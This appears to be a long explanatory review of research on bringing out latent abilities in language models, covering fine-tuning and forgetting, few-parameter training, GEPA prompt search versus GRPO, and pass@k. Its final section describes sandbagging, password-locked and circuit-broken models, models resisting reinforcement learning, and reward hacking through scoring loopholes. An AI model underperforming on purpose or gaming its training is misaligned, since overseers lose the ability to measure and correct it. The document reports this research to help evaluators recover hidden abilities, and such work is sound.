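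### How long a suppressed ability lasts

These experiments used small models and fairly short fine-tuning runs. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that longer training does destroy abilities. They pretrained transformers on an artificial language in which every symbol can be written in six interchangeable ways, much as English has both "sofa" and "couch". They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of the six.

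The share of the models' output that used the dropped forms soon fell from half to almost nothing. But when a dropped form appeared in the input, the models still represented it the same way as its synonyms and used it to predict what came next. This ability began to fail only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two kinds of forgetting respond differently to the learning rate. Luo and colleagues used Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each update so that its size depends mainly on the learning rate η. If the updates keep pushing a weight in the same direction, they add up. If their directions are random, they partly cancel. After *t* steps, the weight has moved by roughly:

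steady push: η × t
random drift: η × √t

The number of steps needed to move a weight a given distance is proportional to 1/η under a steady push and 1/η² under random drift, where η is the learning rate. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make a steady push three times as fast and random drift nine times as fast. In runs at three learning rates, the time the models took to stop producing the dropped forms scaled as 1/η, while the time they took to lose their internal representations scaled as 1/η². This suggests that fine-tuning actively suppresses the output, while the representations are gradually lost as random changes accumulate.

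A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers changed the training objective to stop penalising the dropped forms once they were unlikely enough. Suppression levelled off, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values slowed the decay and sometimes prevented it.

To test ordinary language, Luo and colleagues pretrained an eight-layer model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its ability to tell coherent French sentences from scrambled ones declined only after that. The model recovered French immediately if they reintroduced it before this decline, but relearned it much less readily if they waited until later. They saw the same pattern with Turkish. They also fine-tuned two open coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights,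 to use particular formatting conventions, and there the loss of ability lagged behind the change in output only in some cases.

The wrapper account is therefore best understood as describing the early stage of fine-tuning. Evidence from larger models mostly fits it. In an experiment described in *TuCo* (2025), models that seemed to have lost in-context learning regained it when prompts were translated into languages that were probably absent from the fine-tuning data. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compared differently fine-tuned versions of the same Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2 models. For any given language, the channels (entries in the models' internal vectors) that changed most were largely the same across versions. The paper concludes that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing channels and changes their strength. However, the overlap doesn't show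 that the abilities behind those channels still work equally well.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews research suggesting that about 1,000 examples can be enough for instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The same research suggests that most of the resulting changes affect the model's output style and confidence rather than the facts it has stored.

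### What training does to the representation of the input

Fine-tuning also changes how a model represents the questions it answers. *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B, with a task that has no everyday meaning. Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, treated as a point on a grid. The model has to label each point "Baz" or "Rud" depending on which side of a straight line it falls. The researchers gave the model up to 200 examples of each label, in the same order for in-context learning and fine-tuning, and measured accuracy on all 10,000 possible inputs.

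Prompting and fine-tuning reached similar accuracy at similar speeds but produced different activations. The researchers recorded the vector at the last token of each query after every layer, then calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors for each pair of inputs. The early layers looked much alike under the two methods. By the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, the vectors had collapsed into two clusters, one for each label, that pointed in opposite directions. When the model was given examples in the prompt instead, the vectors still varied with the numbers in the query.

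Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast. Fine-tuning with LoRA weakened the collapse but did not remove it. Freezing the final matrix, which converts vectors into token scores, did not remove it either. The collapse occurred as accuracy improved and continued to deepen after accuracy levelled off.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the wrapper finding, because vectors can have high cosine similarity and still contain the details of their inputs. Suppose two inputs have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have a similarity of 0. If fine-tuning adds 5 to the third entry of both because they share a label, the vectors become (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 5), and their similarity rises to 25/26, or about 0.96. The label now dominates the comparison, but a probe could still recover the first two entries.

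Even so, information that the model represents more weakly than the label may be harder for later layers to use. The researchers suggest this could explain why fine-tuned models sometimes generalise less well from a few examples, and predict that it makes these models harder to adapt to other tasks. They acknowledge their evidence is only correlational.

Prompting also had weaknesses on this task. Llama-3-8B tended to place the dividing line too close to the diagonal, as if the question were which of the two numbers was larger. When the examples in the prompt strictly alternated between the labels, the model continued the pattern and gave every query the same label. Someone who tried only that ordering would conclude that the model could not do the task.

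### How a training run can miss an ability

Fine-tuning can suppress abilities it doesn't use, so a low score afterward may reflect the training run more than the model. Too few examples are a likely cause, since LLaMA-7B did far better after fine-tuning on 512 examples than on eight. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, also warn that fine-tuning may do poorly when examples are scarce. But on the number-pair task, fine-tuning did about as well as prompting even when both had few examples.

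The style of the demonstrations also affects how well a fine-tuned model performs. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) fine-tuned the 4-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 on worked solutions to grade-school maths problems, varying only the style of reasoning. The model scored 64.8% on ordinary test problems and 35.1% on a group of harder or altered ones when the solutions were written in the style of a computer program. It scored 67.6% and 40.1% when more of each solution was a review of earlier steps. A tester who used only the first style would have underestimated the model by about five points on the harder problems, with no sign of the error. Demonstrations from a weaker solver are a more obvious problem, because supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the solver's mistakes along with its correct steps.

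Training on a narrow answer format can raise a model's score at first without improving its ability, then make its performance worse. A model that writes "The capital is Paris" when the scoring program expects "Paris" will score higher after a few examples without learning any geography. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) treats this format learning as a brief early phase, separate from acquiring an ability. Further training on a single format can suppress other ways of responding, just as Luo and colleagues' models stopped producing the dropped forms. Losing written reasoning is the most damaging case. GPT-3 scored about a quarter as high after fine-tuning on bare answers as it did after fine-tuning on full solutions.

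A learning rate can be too low or too high. When b's had been rare in pretraining, Jain and colleagues' models learned to count them properly only at the higher of two rates, and only if the training strings sometimes broke the one-more-b pattern. At the lower rate, the models would have seemed unable to count b's. Too high a rate makes the decay that Luo and colleagues measured happen sooner. With ten times the learning rate, a model reaches the same degree of suppression in a tenth of the steps but the same degree of decay in a hundredth, which leaves fewer steps between learning the task and losing anything else. A single run at a default setting is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

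Fine-tuning can also damage in-context learning. A typical run trains on questions without examples, so nothing in the training preserves the model's ability to match a question to examples in a prompt. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) analyses transformers with linear attention and shows that updating all the attention matrices can harm in-context learning, whereas updating only the value matrices preserves it and improves answers to questions without examples. This makes sense, because the query and key matrices, which match a question to examples, then stay the same.

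Lee and colleagues found that including some few-shot prompts in the fine-tuning data mainly helps in-context learning on the task being trained, and makes it worse on other tasks. A tester who fine-tunes a model and then adds examples to the prompt may therefore gain less than expected.

A model can fail after fine-tuning even if training suppressed nothing. Lampinen and colleagues' model, for instance, failed on reversed facts because it had never learned the facts in a form it could use in reverse.

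### Unlocking an ability with a few trained numbers

Fine-tuning can also bring out an ability by changing very few parameters. In 2025, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reported experiments that trained only a small, randomly chosen set of a model's parameters and froze the rest. The experiments measured how much this closed the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training a few thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Recovery followed a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. This pattern held across task types, model families and model sizes.

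Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with a modified version of LoRA. An ordinary LoRA adapter for a large model has at least a few million trainable numbers. Theirs takes the strongest directions already in each weight matrix and trains a short list of numbers that controls how they are recombined. Every layer can share the same list, so the whole adapter can have as few as one trainable number.

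Morris and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the grade-school math problems from Cobbe and colleagues, training only 13 or 120 numbers. Before this training, the model solved 76% of the problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 91% with 13 numbers and 95% with 120, while supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning needs more trained numbers because the model must also store the incidental wording of the demonstrations. With 100 to 1,000 times as many, supervised fine-tuning could match reinforcement learning. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts millions of numbers or more.

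The same method worked on harder mathematics, though less evenly. These are average scores over six sets of problems after reinforcement learning:

| Model | Untrained | Few numbers trained | All weights trained | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 53.2% (196 numbers) | 55.2% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 45.0% (252 numbers) | 48.0% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2% | 43.7% (196 numbers) | 59.5% | 29% |

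If training only thirteen numbers unlocks an ability, that suggests the model already had it. At 16 bits each, those numbers hold 26 bytes, enough for a short phrase. A method for solving word problems couldn't fit in that space, let alone the arithmetic and vocabulary it relies on. Most of the computation must therefore come from the frozen weights, and the trained numbers can only change how the model uses it. Morris and colleagues think the main change may be in style, such as writing longer solutions.

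Donoway and colleagues turned this reasoning into a measurement that doesn't depend on counting parameters. It adds up how much worse the model predicts each training answer, just before training on it, than it will predict new answers at the end:

excess description length = sum over i of (loss on answer i before training on it − final test loss)

Suppose the final loss is 0.2 bits per answer. If a model's loss is 3.2 bits on the first answer and 0.2 on every later one, it has absorbed 3 bits. If the loss instead falls steadily from 3.2 to 0.2 over 1,000 answers, it has absorbed about 1,500. Both models start and finish with the same loss, but the first probably needed only a hint about the task, while the second had much more to learn. The total can be negative if training damages the model's predictions, for instance because of a very high learning rate or too many passes over the data.

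*Bits That Count* applied the measure to real models in 2026, on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and sometimes a single example was enough. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. Comparing cases with and without the existing ability provides better evidence than a small parameter count alone.

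A low information count doesn't prove that a model already had an ability, because some new skills are simple to describe. A model that can already do the sums could learn to add one to every answer from only a few bits of information. Donoway and colleagues make a related point with toy models, in which one example can remove much of the uncertainty about the underlying rule. A low count is most convincing as evidence when the ability would take a lot of information to teach from scratch.

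The recovery figures take full fine-tuning as the ceiling, so they also don't measure what full fine-tuning misses. Models with deliberately locked abilities, such as those in *The Elicitation Game*, avoid this problem.

The results of Morris and colleagues cover only mathematics, and Llama models typically needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, so some of what the training unlocked could be memory rather than reasoning. The starting score is also uncertain. Before the added training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 76% of the grade-school problems in one experiment, but 88% in the baseline figures that Morris and colleagues took from another study. That 12-point difference is nearly as large as the 15 points gained from training 13 parameters.

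This makes it plausible that a better prompt could have produced part of the same gain. 208 bits is as much information as a prompt of about 14 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry. Such a prompt may not exist, though, because a change repeated in every layer can have effects that no short text would have.

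## Can searching for a better prompt beat reinforcement learning?

Testing whether a prompt can match a training run requires searching for the prompt about as hard as training searches for weights. Finding the best prompt is NP-hard in the worst case, but programs called prompt optimisers often find good ones by writing many versions and scoring them. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim for these programs, reporting that prompt search beat reinforcement learning on five of six tasks while running the model far fewer times. Later studies also found that prompt search takes little time and compute, but reinforcement learning finished ahead in the studies that trained for longer.

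### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is designed for systems that may call a language model several times per question, with a separate prompt for each call. It starts from plain prompts and repeats a loop:

1. It picks a version of the system and runs it on three training questions, keeping the full transcripts.
2. A scoring program returns a score for each run, along with a comment in words where one is available. For a coding task, the comment might be the compiler's error message. For a search task, it lists the documents that the system has failed to find.
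3. A language model reads the current prompt, the transcripts and the comments, works out what went wrong and rewrites one of the prompts.
4. GEPA runs the new version on the same three questions. If the score rises, GEPA tests the new version on a separate validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation set.

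GEPA's pool includes prompts that do best on some questions even if their average is poor. Suppose prompt A solves validation questions 1, 2 and 3, and prompt B solves only question 4. An optimiser that always built on the prompt with the best average would drop B and lose whatever in it solves question 4. GEPA keeps both and chooses between them in proportion to the number of questions on which each leads, so it builds on B a quarter of the time. It drops a prompt that solves only question 1, because A solves that question and two others. On four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always building on the best prompt.

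One of the tasks was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The system searches once, summarises what it found and then searches again. The original prompt for the second search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, is about a page long. It tells the model that the first search used the question itself, and that the new query should look for whatever is still missing rather than rephrase the question. In the prompt's example, the summary covers the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the query should be "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

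GPT-4.1 Mini could presumably write such a query before the prompt was changed. The original prompt did not include the fact that a first search had taken place, so the new prompt partly unlocks an ability and partly supplies information about the system that no model could have had in its weights.

### The comparison with GRPO

The rival method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning fine-tuning. How strongly training favours an attempt depends on its advantage within a group of attempts at the same question:

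advantage = (attempt's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If one of four attempts scores 1 and the others score 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Agrawal and colleagues applied both methods to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. An attempt here means one run of the whole system on one question. GRPO had 24,000 attempts on every task:

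| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-article questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
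| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO by about 6 points on average and by 19 at most. A variant that also merges candidate prompts beat GRPO by 21 points on HotpotQA. The paper's claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer attempts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. Counting its whole budget, GEPA used about a sixth as many attempts as GRPO.

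Nearly all of GEPA's lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, its average advantage is only 0.7 points. GRPO scored 6 points higher on AIME-2025, but that test has 30 problems, so the gap is fewer than two problems.

GEPA also works on models whose weights are not public. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average on the same tasks from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3-8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0, so much of what the search found must be useful information about the tasks rather than wording that suits one model.

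Some of that information concerns the form of the answer. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt contained reminders about particular areas of mathematics, as well as rules to put only the answer in a box and to give exact values instead of decimals. Part of the gain probably came from answers that were already mathematically correct but that the scoring program had rejected because of their form.

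Agrawal and colleagues also used the same search to find instructions that would make a model fail. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%, though the model had lost none of its mathematical ability. Most of its responses ended with the placeholder copied from the answer template instead of an answer.

### What a written diagnosis adds

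Agrawal and colleagues attribute GEPA's efficiency to the amount of information in its feedback. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, so 24,000 of them carry at most 3 kilobytes. A comment that names the missing article gives much more information about what went wrong, and a model can use it to derive a general rule from one failure. On one task, GEPA matched GRPO's best validation score after learning from only six attempts, not counting those it used to test candidate prompts.

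This explanation fits the results, since GEPA had its largest leads on the two tasks whose comments list the missing documents. But GRPO never saw the comments, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of GEPA's lead comes from changing the prompt rather than the weights. The model that rewrites the prompts can also contribute its own knowledge.

Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity is Enough*, tested how much the diagnosis matters. They work for UiPath, a company that sells AI agents, and built a simpler optimiser in which one model reads transcripts and revises the prompts. They then hid everything from that model except the overall score. GPT-4.1 Mini answered the questions throughout, and the scores are averages over five runs:

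| Model that wrote the prompts | Task | With transcripts | Overall score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | HotpotQA | 68.5% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5 | HotpotQA | 68.2% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5 | Database queries | 77.1% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5 | Scheduling meetings | 71.1% | 36.1% |

Without transcripts, GPT-4.1 Mini never improved on the original HotpotQA prompt. GPT-5 did almost as well without them as with them, probably because it had already learned what such a task requires. It hadn't learned this for the company's own scheduling task, where its prompts did worse than the original one (51.4%). A written diagnosis therefore matters most when the model writing the prompt hasn't already learned what the task requires. But hiding the transcripts lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's score by less than 3 points on each of the three other public tests, so HotpotQA is an extreme case.

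These results make it harder to measure latent ability with prompt search. When GPT-5 writes a prompt for a weaker model, some of the gain may come from GPT-5's knowledge of the task. To test what the weaker model can do by itself, testers should have it write its own prompts, or at least check that GPT-5's prompts contain no solutions.

Diagnosis may also be less important than trying many prompts. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested a method without diagnosis. A model wrote each prompt after seeing a few randomly chosen solved examples, and the program kept the prompt that scored best on validation questions. With fewer than half as many attempts, this method matched GEPA's average of 61.1% on GPT-4.1 Mini. GEPA led by 6 points on HotpotQA and almost 5 on LiveBench-Math, while the simpler method did better on HoVer and PUPA. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences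 mean little. The result is still compatible with the information argument, because solved examples also give the writer far more information about a task than a score does.

Prompt search can also fail. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* reports that with 250 attempts, 15 of 21 GEPA runs returned the starting prompt unchanged, though with 1,000 attempts only 5% did. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), GEPA used about 8,000 attempts to try to make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions in the same cases as human respondents did, and never improved on the original prompt. One weakness is that GEPA bases each rewrite on only three examples. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) note in *AdaGEPA* that a revision that fixes those three can leave other errors in place or spoil behaviour that was already right. Zhou and Cheng (2026) note in *Explore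 More, Validate Less* that if the system answers all three correctly, GEPA has used those attempts without finding an error to learn from.

More searching can make the final prompt worse. When Chen tripled the number of attempts on LiveBench-Math, the validation score went up but the test score went down. The more prompts a program compares on the same few questions, the more likely it is that the best-scoring prompt did well by chance.

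### Whether GRPO had a fair chance

In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, GRPO raised the HotpotQA score by one point and slightly lowered the IFBench score. These small changes suggest the training had barely begun to work. Each of the 500 training steps used four questions with 12 attempts each. According to the listed settings, gradients accumulated for 20 steps before each update. If those are the same training steps, the weights changed only 25 times. The researchers tried several learning rates and other settings by hand, but they did not train for longer. They note that recent work with GRPO often uses hundreds of thousands of attempts.

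LoRA adapters are a less likely cause, since Morris and colleagues got large gains from training just 13 parameters. Agrawal and colleagues also found a similar gap with full fine-tuning, though they tried it on only one task, a simplified version of HoVer.

The scores are also uncertain. Agrawal and colleagues reported 59.3% for GPT-4.1 Mini on AIME-2025 with GEPA's prompt, but when Dumitrescu and colleagues reran the published prompts five times, none averaged more than 50.7%. Chen's starting score for Qwen3-8B on AIME-2025 was 47.3%, 20 points above the starting score in the original paper and 9 points above what GRPO reached in that paper. A difference in settings, such as how long the model may reason, could easily account for this, and on that test the settings evidently mattered more than the choice between GEPA and GRPO.

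Longer training reverses the result. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a paper whose lead authors include the first author of GEPA, trained Qwen3-8B with a close relative of GRPO on CodeIO, which asks what a piece of code will output, and on a harder version of HoVer. Each step used 256 attempts. By step 1,100, where they compared the CodeIO scores, the model had made about 282,000 attempts, almost 12 times as many as in the original comparison:

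| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompt | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| GEPA prompt alone | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| GEPA prompt first, then reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| Alternating between the two | 43.7% | 22.9% |

On each of the two tasks, GEPA's prompt gave about 40% of the gain that reinforcement learning gave. This shows that GEPA's lead over reinforcement learning doesn't hold in general. It doesn't prove that longer training would have won on the six original tasks, because those were not rerun.

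*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) found the same order on three other tasks, using a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. Each task had a loophole in its scoring, such as a reward for agreeing with a false belief if the user seemed to trust AI. On two of the three, no GEPA prompt fully matched reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model as GEPA did.

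A prompt can lose to reinforcement learning either because no prompt produces the better behaviour or because the search missed one that does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that comparative studies should distinguish these explanations. Biddulph and Carroll's results show that a failed search was at least part of the reason. When they gave the prompt writer answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning, GEPA found significantly better prompts in at least one task, and the original model could already follow them.

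### Searching and training together

In the last row of Tiwari and colleagues' table, GEPA revised a set of prompts after every six training steps, and each group of attempts used several of these prompts. Because the advantage compares attempts within a group, the model learned from differences between prompts as well as from chance variation. On both tasks, this matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in a third as many steps. It took about half as many attempts in total, including the extra ones GEPA needs.

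Finding a good prompt first and then training with it fixed gave the model a higher starting point but no lasting benefit. Reinforcement learning alone eventually caught up, presumably because the weights learned whatever the prompt had supplied. Alternating between prompt search and training works better because the prompt and the weights adapt to each other. Giving the jointly trained weights a prompt written for the original model lowered accuracy on HoVer-hard from 21.2% to 17.9%.

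How much the trained weights and the new prompts each contribute depends on the task. On HoVer-hard, the weights alone scored 11.6%, the prompts alone 10.6%, and the two together 21.2%. On mathematics, nearly all the improvement came from the weights. The researchers attribute this to the model they used there, which was worse at following instructions. Prompt search can only bring out what a model will do when asked, so it may reveal little about models that follow instructions badly.

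Joint training also did less damage to other abilities. When a model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning alone was then trained on HoVer-hard, its accuracy fell to about zero within 40 steps. A model whose training had alternated between prompts and weights learned HoVer-hard about as well as a model with no mathematics training. Its weights had changed less, probably because the prompts held some of the information about the first task.

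Prompt search can also help on problems where every attempt fails, so GRPO has nothing to learn from. *P²O* (2026) uses GEPA to look for prompts that get the model to solve such problems during training. Tiwari and colleagues tested an artificial task of this sort, finding a path between two points in a network. Reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress for 250 steps. With GEPA, the model began to succeed around step 50, because the written feedback showed where each path went wrong.

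### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

When reinforcement learning raises a score from 2.6% to 19.7%, the model may have learned something new, or it may now do reliably what it used to do only occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others:

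chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and training changes the chance of success on each:

| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 93% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Training has almost doubled the score for a single attempt, but the model can no longer solve problem B. With 100 attempts, the untrained model does better. If training had instead raised the success rate on problem B from 0% to 30%, the trained model would score higher at every *k*, which would suggest a new ability.

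According to Chen's summary, Yue and colleagues used pass@k in 2025 to argue that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens the base model's sampling distribution. That is, the trained model more often produces good answers that the base model could already produce. If this is right, reinforcement learning and prompt search draw on the same latent ability, and reinforcement learning is usually better at making it dependable.

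The results with 13 trained numbers support this view, since 26 bytes can hold very little new information. Another of Chen's experiments also supports it. A model with 7 billion weights wrote prompts for various tasks. One version learned from the prompts' scores by reinforcement learning, while the other stayed frozen and kept its best prompts. The two versions tied on classification. The trained version led by 4.4 points on working out an instruction from examples, but the frozen version caught up after running for about three times as long. The trained version also led by about 2 points on general knowledge questions and open-ended tasks, where Chen did not test longer runs.

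The model in Tiwari and colleagues' network task began with almost no successes and eventually learned to find paths, but its low initial score doesn't prove that it lacked the ability. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts will contain no success 92% of the time. Reinforcement learning without outside help needs at least an occasional success, so the model must have found some paths before it learned to find them regularly.

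Training also leaves much of a model's ability unreliable. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that a GRPO-trained model's pass@k on a set of competition problems rose from 73.5% at the smallest *k* to 97.5% at the largest. The model could therefore solve many problems that it would often fail on a single try.

Pass@k is an imperfect test of ability, because a model can succeed by lucky guessing when *k* is large. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 different random guesses would include the right one about a quarter of the time. Pass@k can also miss abilities that depend on a long series of steps. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts, which is too rare to detect with any practical value of *k*. If training only makes each step more reliable,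 raising its success rate to 95%, the model will solve the problem 36% of the time.

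## Which method recovers abilities that were deliberately hidden?

Password-locked models do a task well only when the prompt contains a certain string. The score with this password shows researchers how well the model can do the task, so they can measure how much of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores a method closes without the password.

Researchers also use locked models as stand-ins for models that sandbag. Sandbagging is harder to overcome than a badly worded prompt because the underperformance depends on a cue in the input, and a tester who rewords the request may leave that cue in place. In experiments so far, fine-tuning on good demonstrations has unlocked these models more reliably than prompting, sometimes with only one demonstration. Prompting has done better in some multiple-choice tests, and both methods have failed on a few locks.

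### What a few demonstrations recover

Greenblatt and colleagues ran the first systematic test in 2024. They used passwords to lock the abilities of models with about 7 billion weights in four areas: writing code, competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. Without the password, each model imitated a weaker one. In the main coding experiment, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights performed like one with 1 billion.

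The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on good solutions without the password. On tasks that need a long answer, one demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice tasks needed a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a full written answer gives the model more information and is harder to memorise. A choice between four letters carries at most two bits, so four such demonstrations supply at most eight, and a model can fit them by memorising four letters without changing how it answers other questions.

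The quality of the demonstrations limited what fine-tuning could recover. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their full ability, however many demonstrations they were trained on. On explaining mistakes in code, training on good reference answers still left a large gap, which almost closed when the demonstrations came from the strong model whose behaviour the lock was hiding. Testers won't have such demonstrations when the hidden ability exceeds that of the people or models writing them.

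Prompting recovered almost nothing unless the prompt contained something very close to the password. Solved examples didn't help, and neither did simple jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions. The researchers had trained the model to underperform on the multiple-choice questions even after a correct example. They hadn't done this for mathematics, but solved examples failed there too.

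Training on demonstrations from one subject often unlocked abilities in others. Training only on algebra recovered about as much of a model's mathematical ability as training on every category. Training on code could improve mathematics, and vice versa. Transfer usually occurred even when each subject had its own password, though it was less consistent between subjects in the multiple-choice test. Demonstrations from a subject that had not been used to create the lock were not very effective.

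### When reinforcement learning gets stuck

If testers have no good demonstrations but can recognise a good answer, they can use reinforcement learning. In one of Greenblatt and colleagues' methods, the model attempted 640 problems per round, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best attempts. Over 50 rounds, this recovered most of the hidden ability at coding and explaining mistakes, as long as the weaker model that the locked model imitated was reasonably good.

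When the imitated model was poor, reinforcement learning slowed down or never started. The 1-billion-weight model was very bad at competition mathematics, so a model imitating it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. At the extreme, the locked model produced random tokens, and reinforcement learning recovered nothing. Even a fully intact ability can stay hidden in this way. If a locked model succeeds on one attempt in a million, there is a 97% chance that all 32,000 attempts over 50 rounds will fail.

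Even poor demonstrations can get reinforcement learning started. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026), Ryd and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, separately and together. According to a summary from MATS, the research fellowship programme behind the study, reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the models to exploit weaknesses in the scoring. Fine-tuning alone fell short when the demonstrations came from a much weaker model. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* reports that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88–99% of full performance. Fine-tuning apparently got the models to try correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then reward.

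*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) shows that models might also resist reinforcement learning, though supervised fine-tuning quickly recovered the hidden abilities in the paper's experiments.

### Prompting against harder locks

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared a wider range of methods on ordinary password-locked models and on circuit-broken ones, which were trained further so that their internal activations also changed when the password was missing.

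Prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs, failed on the multiple-choice questions. Combining methods tended to work better than using one alone, and the researchers recommended fine-tuning wherever testers can use it.

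Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, took new measurements on both kinds of model. "Prefilled reply" means that the tester writes the start of the model's answer, with a phrase that commits it to giving the correct option. Instruct models had instruction tuning before the lock, and base models did not. The figures are accuracy in percent:

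| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled reply | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

Prompts clearly beat fine-tuning on the password-locked models. Fine-tuning was probably at a disadvantage, because the study's main experiments used only four demonstrations and Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. Its results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points over five runs of full fine-tuning on the password-locked base model. The table is good evidence that prompts can recover more than fine-tuning from a handful of examples, but it provides little evidence about fine-tuning with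 plenty of data.

The circuit-broken base model scored 60.8% with a prefilled reply but 26.8% with five examples, about the same as guessing among four options. Someone who tried only the examples would have concluded that the model knew nothing about the subject. On the circuit-broken instruct model, neither prompt did much better than guessing, and fine-tuning did only slightly better.

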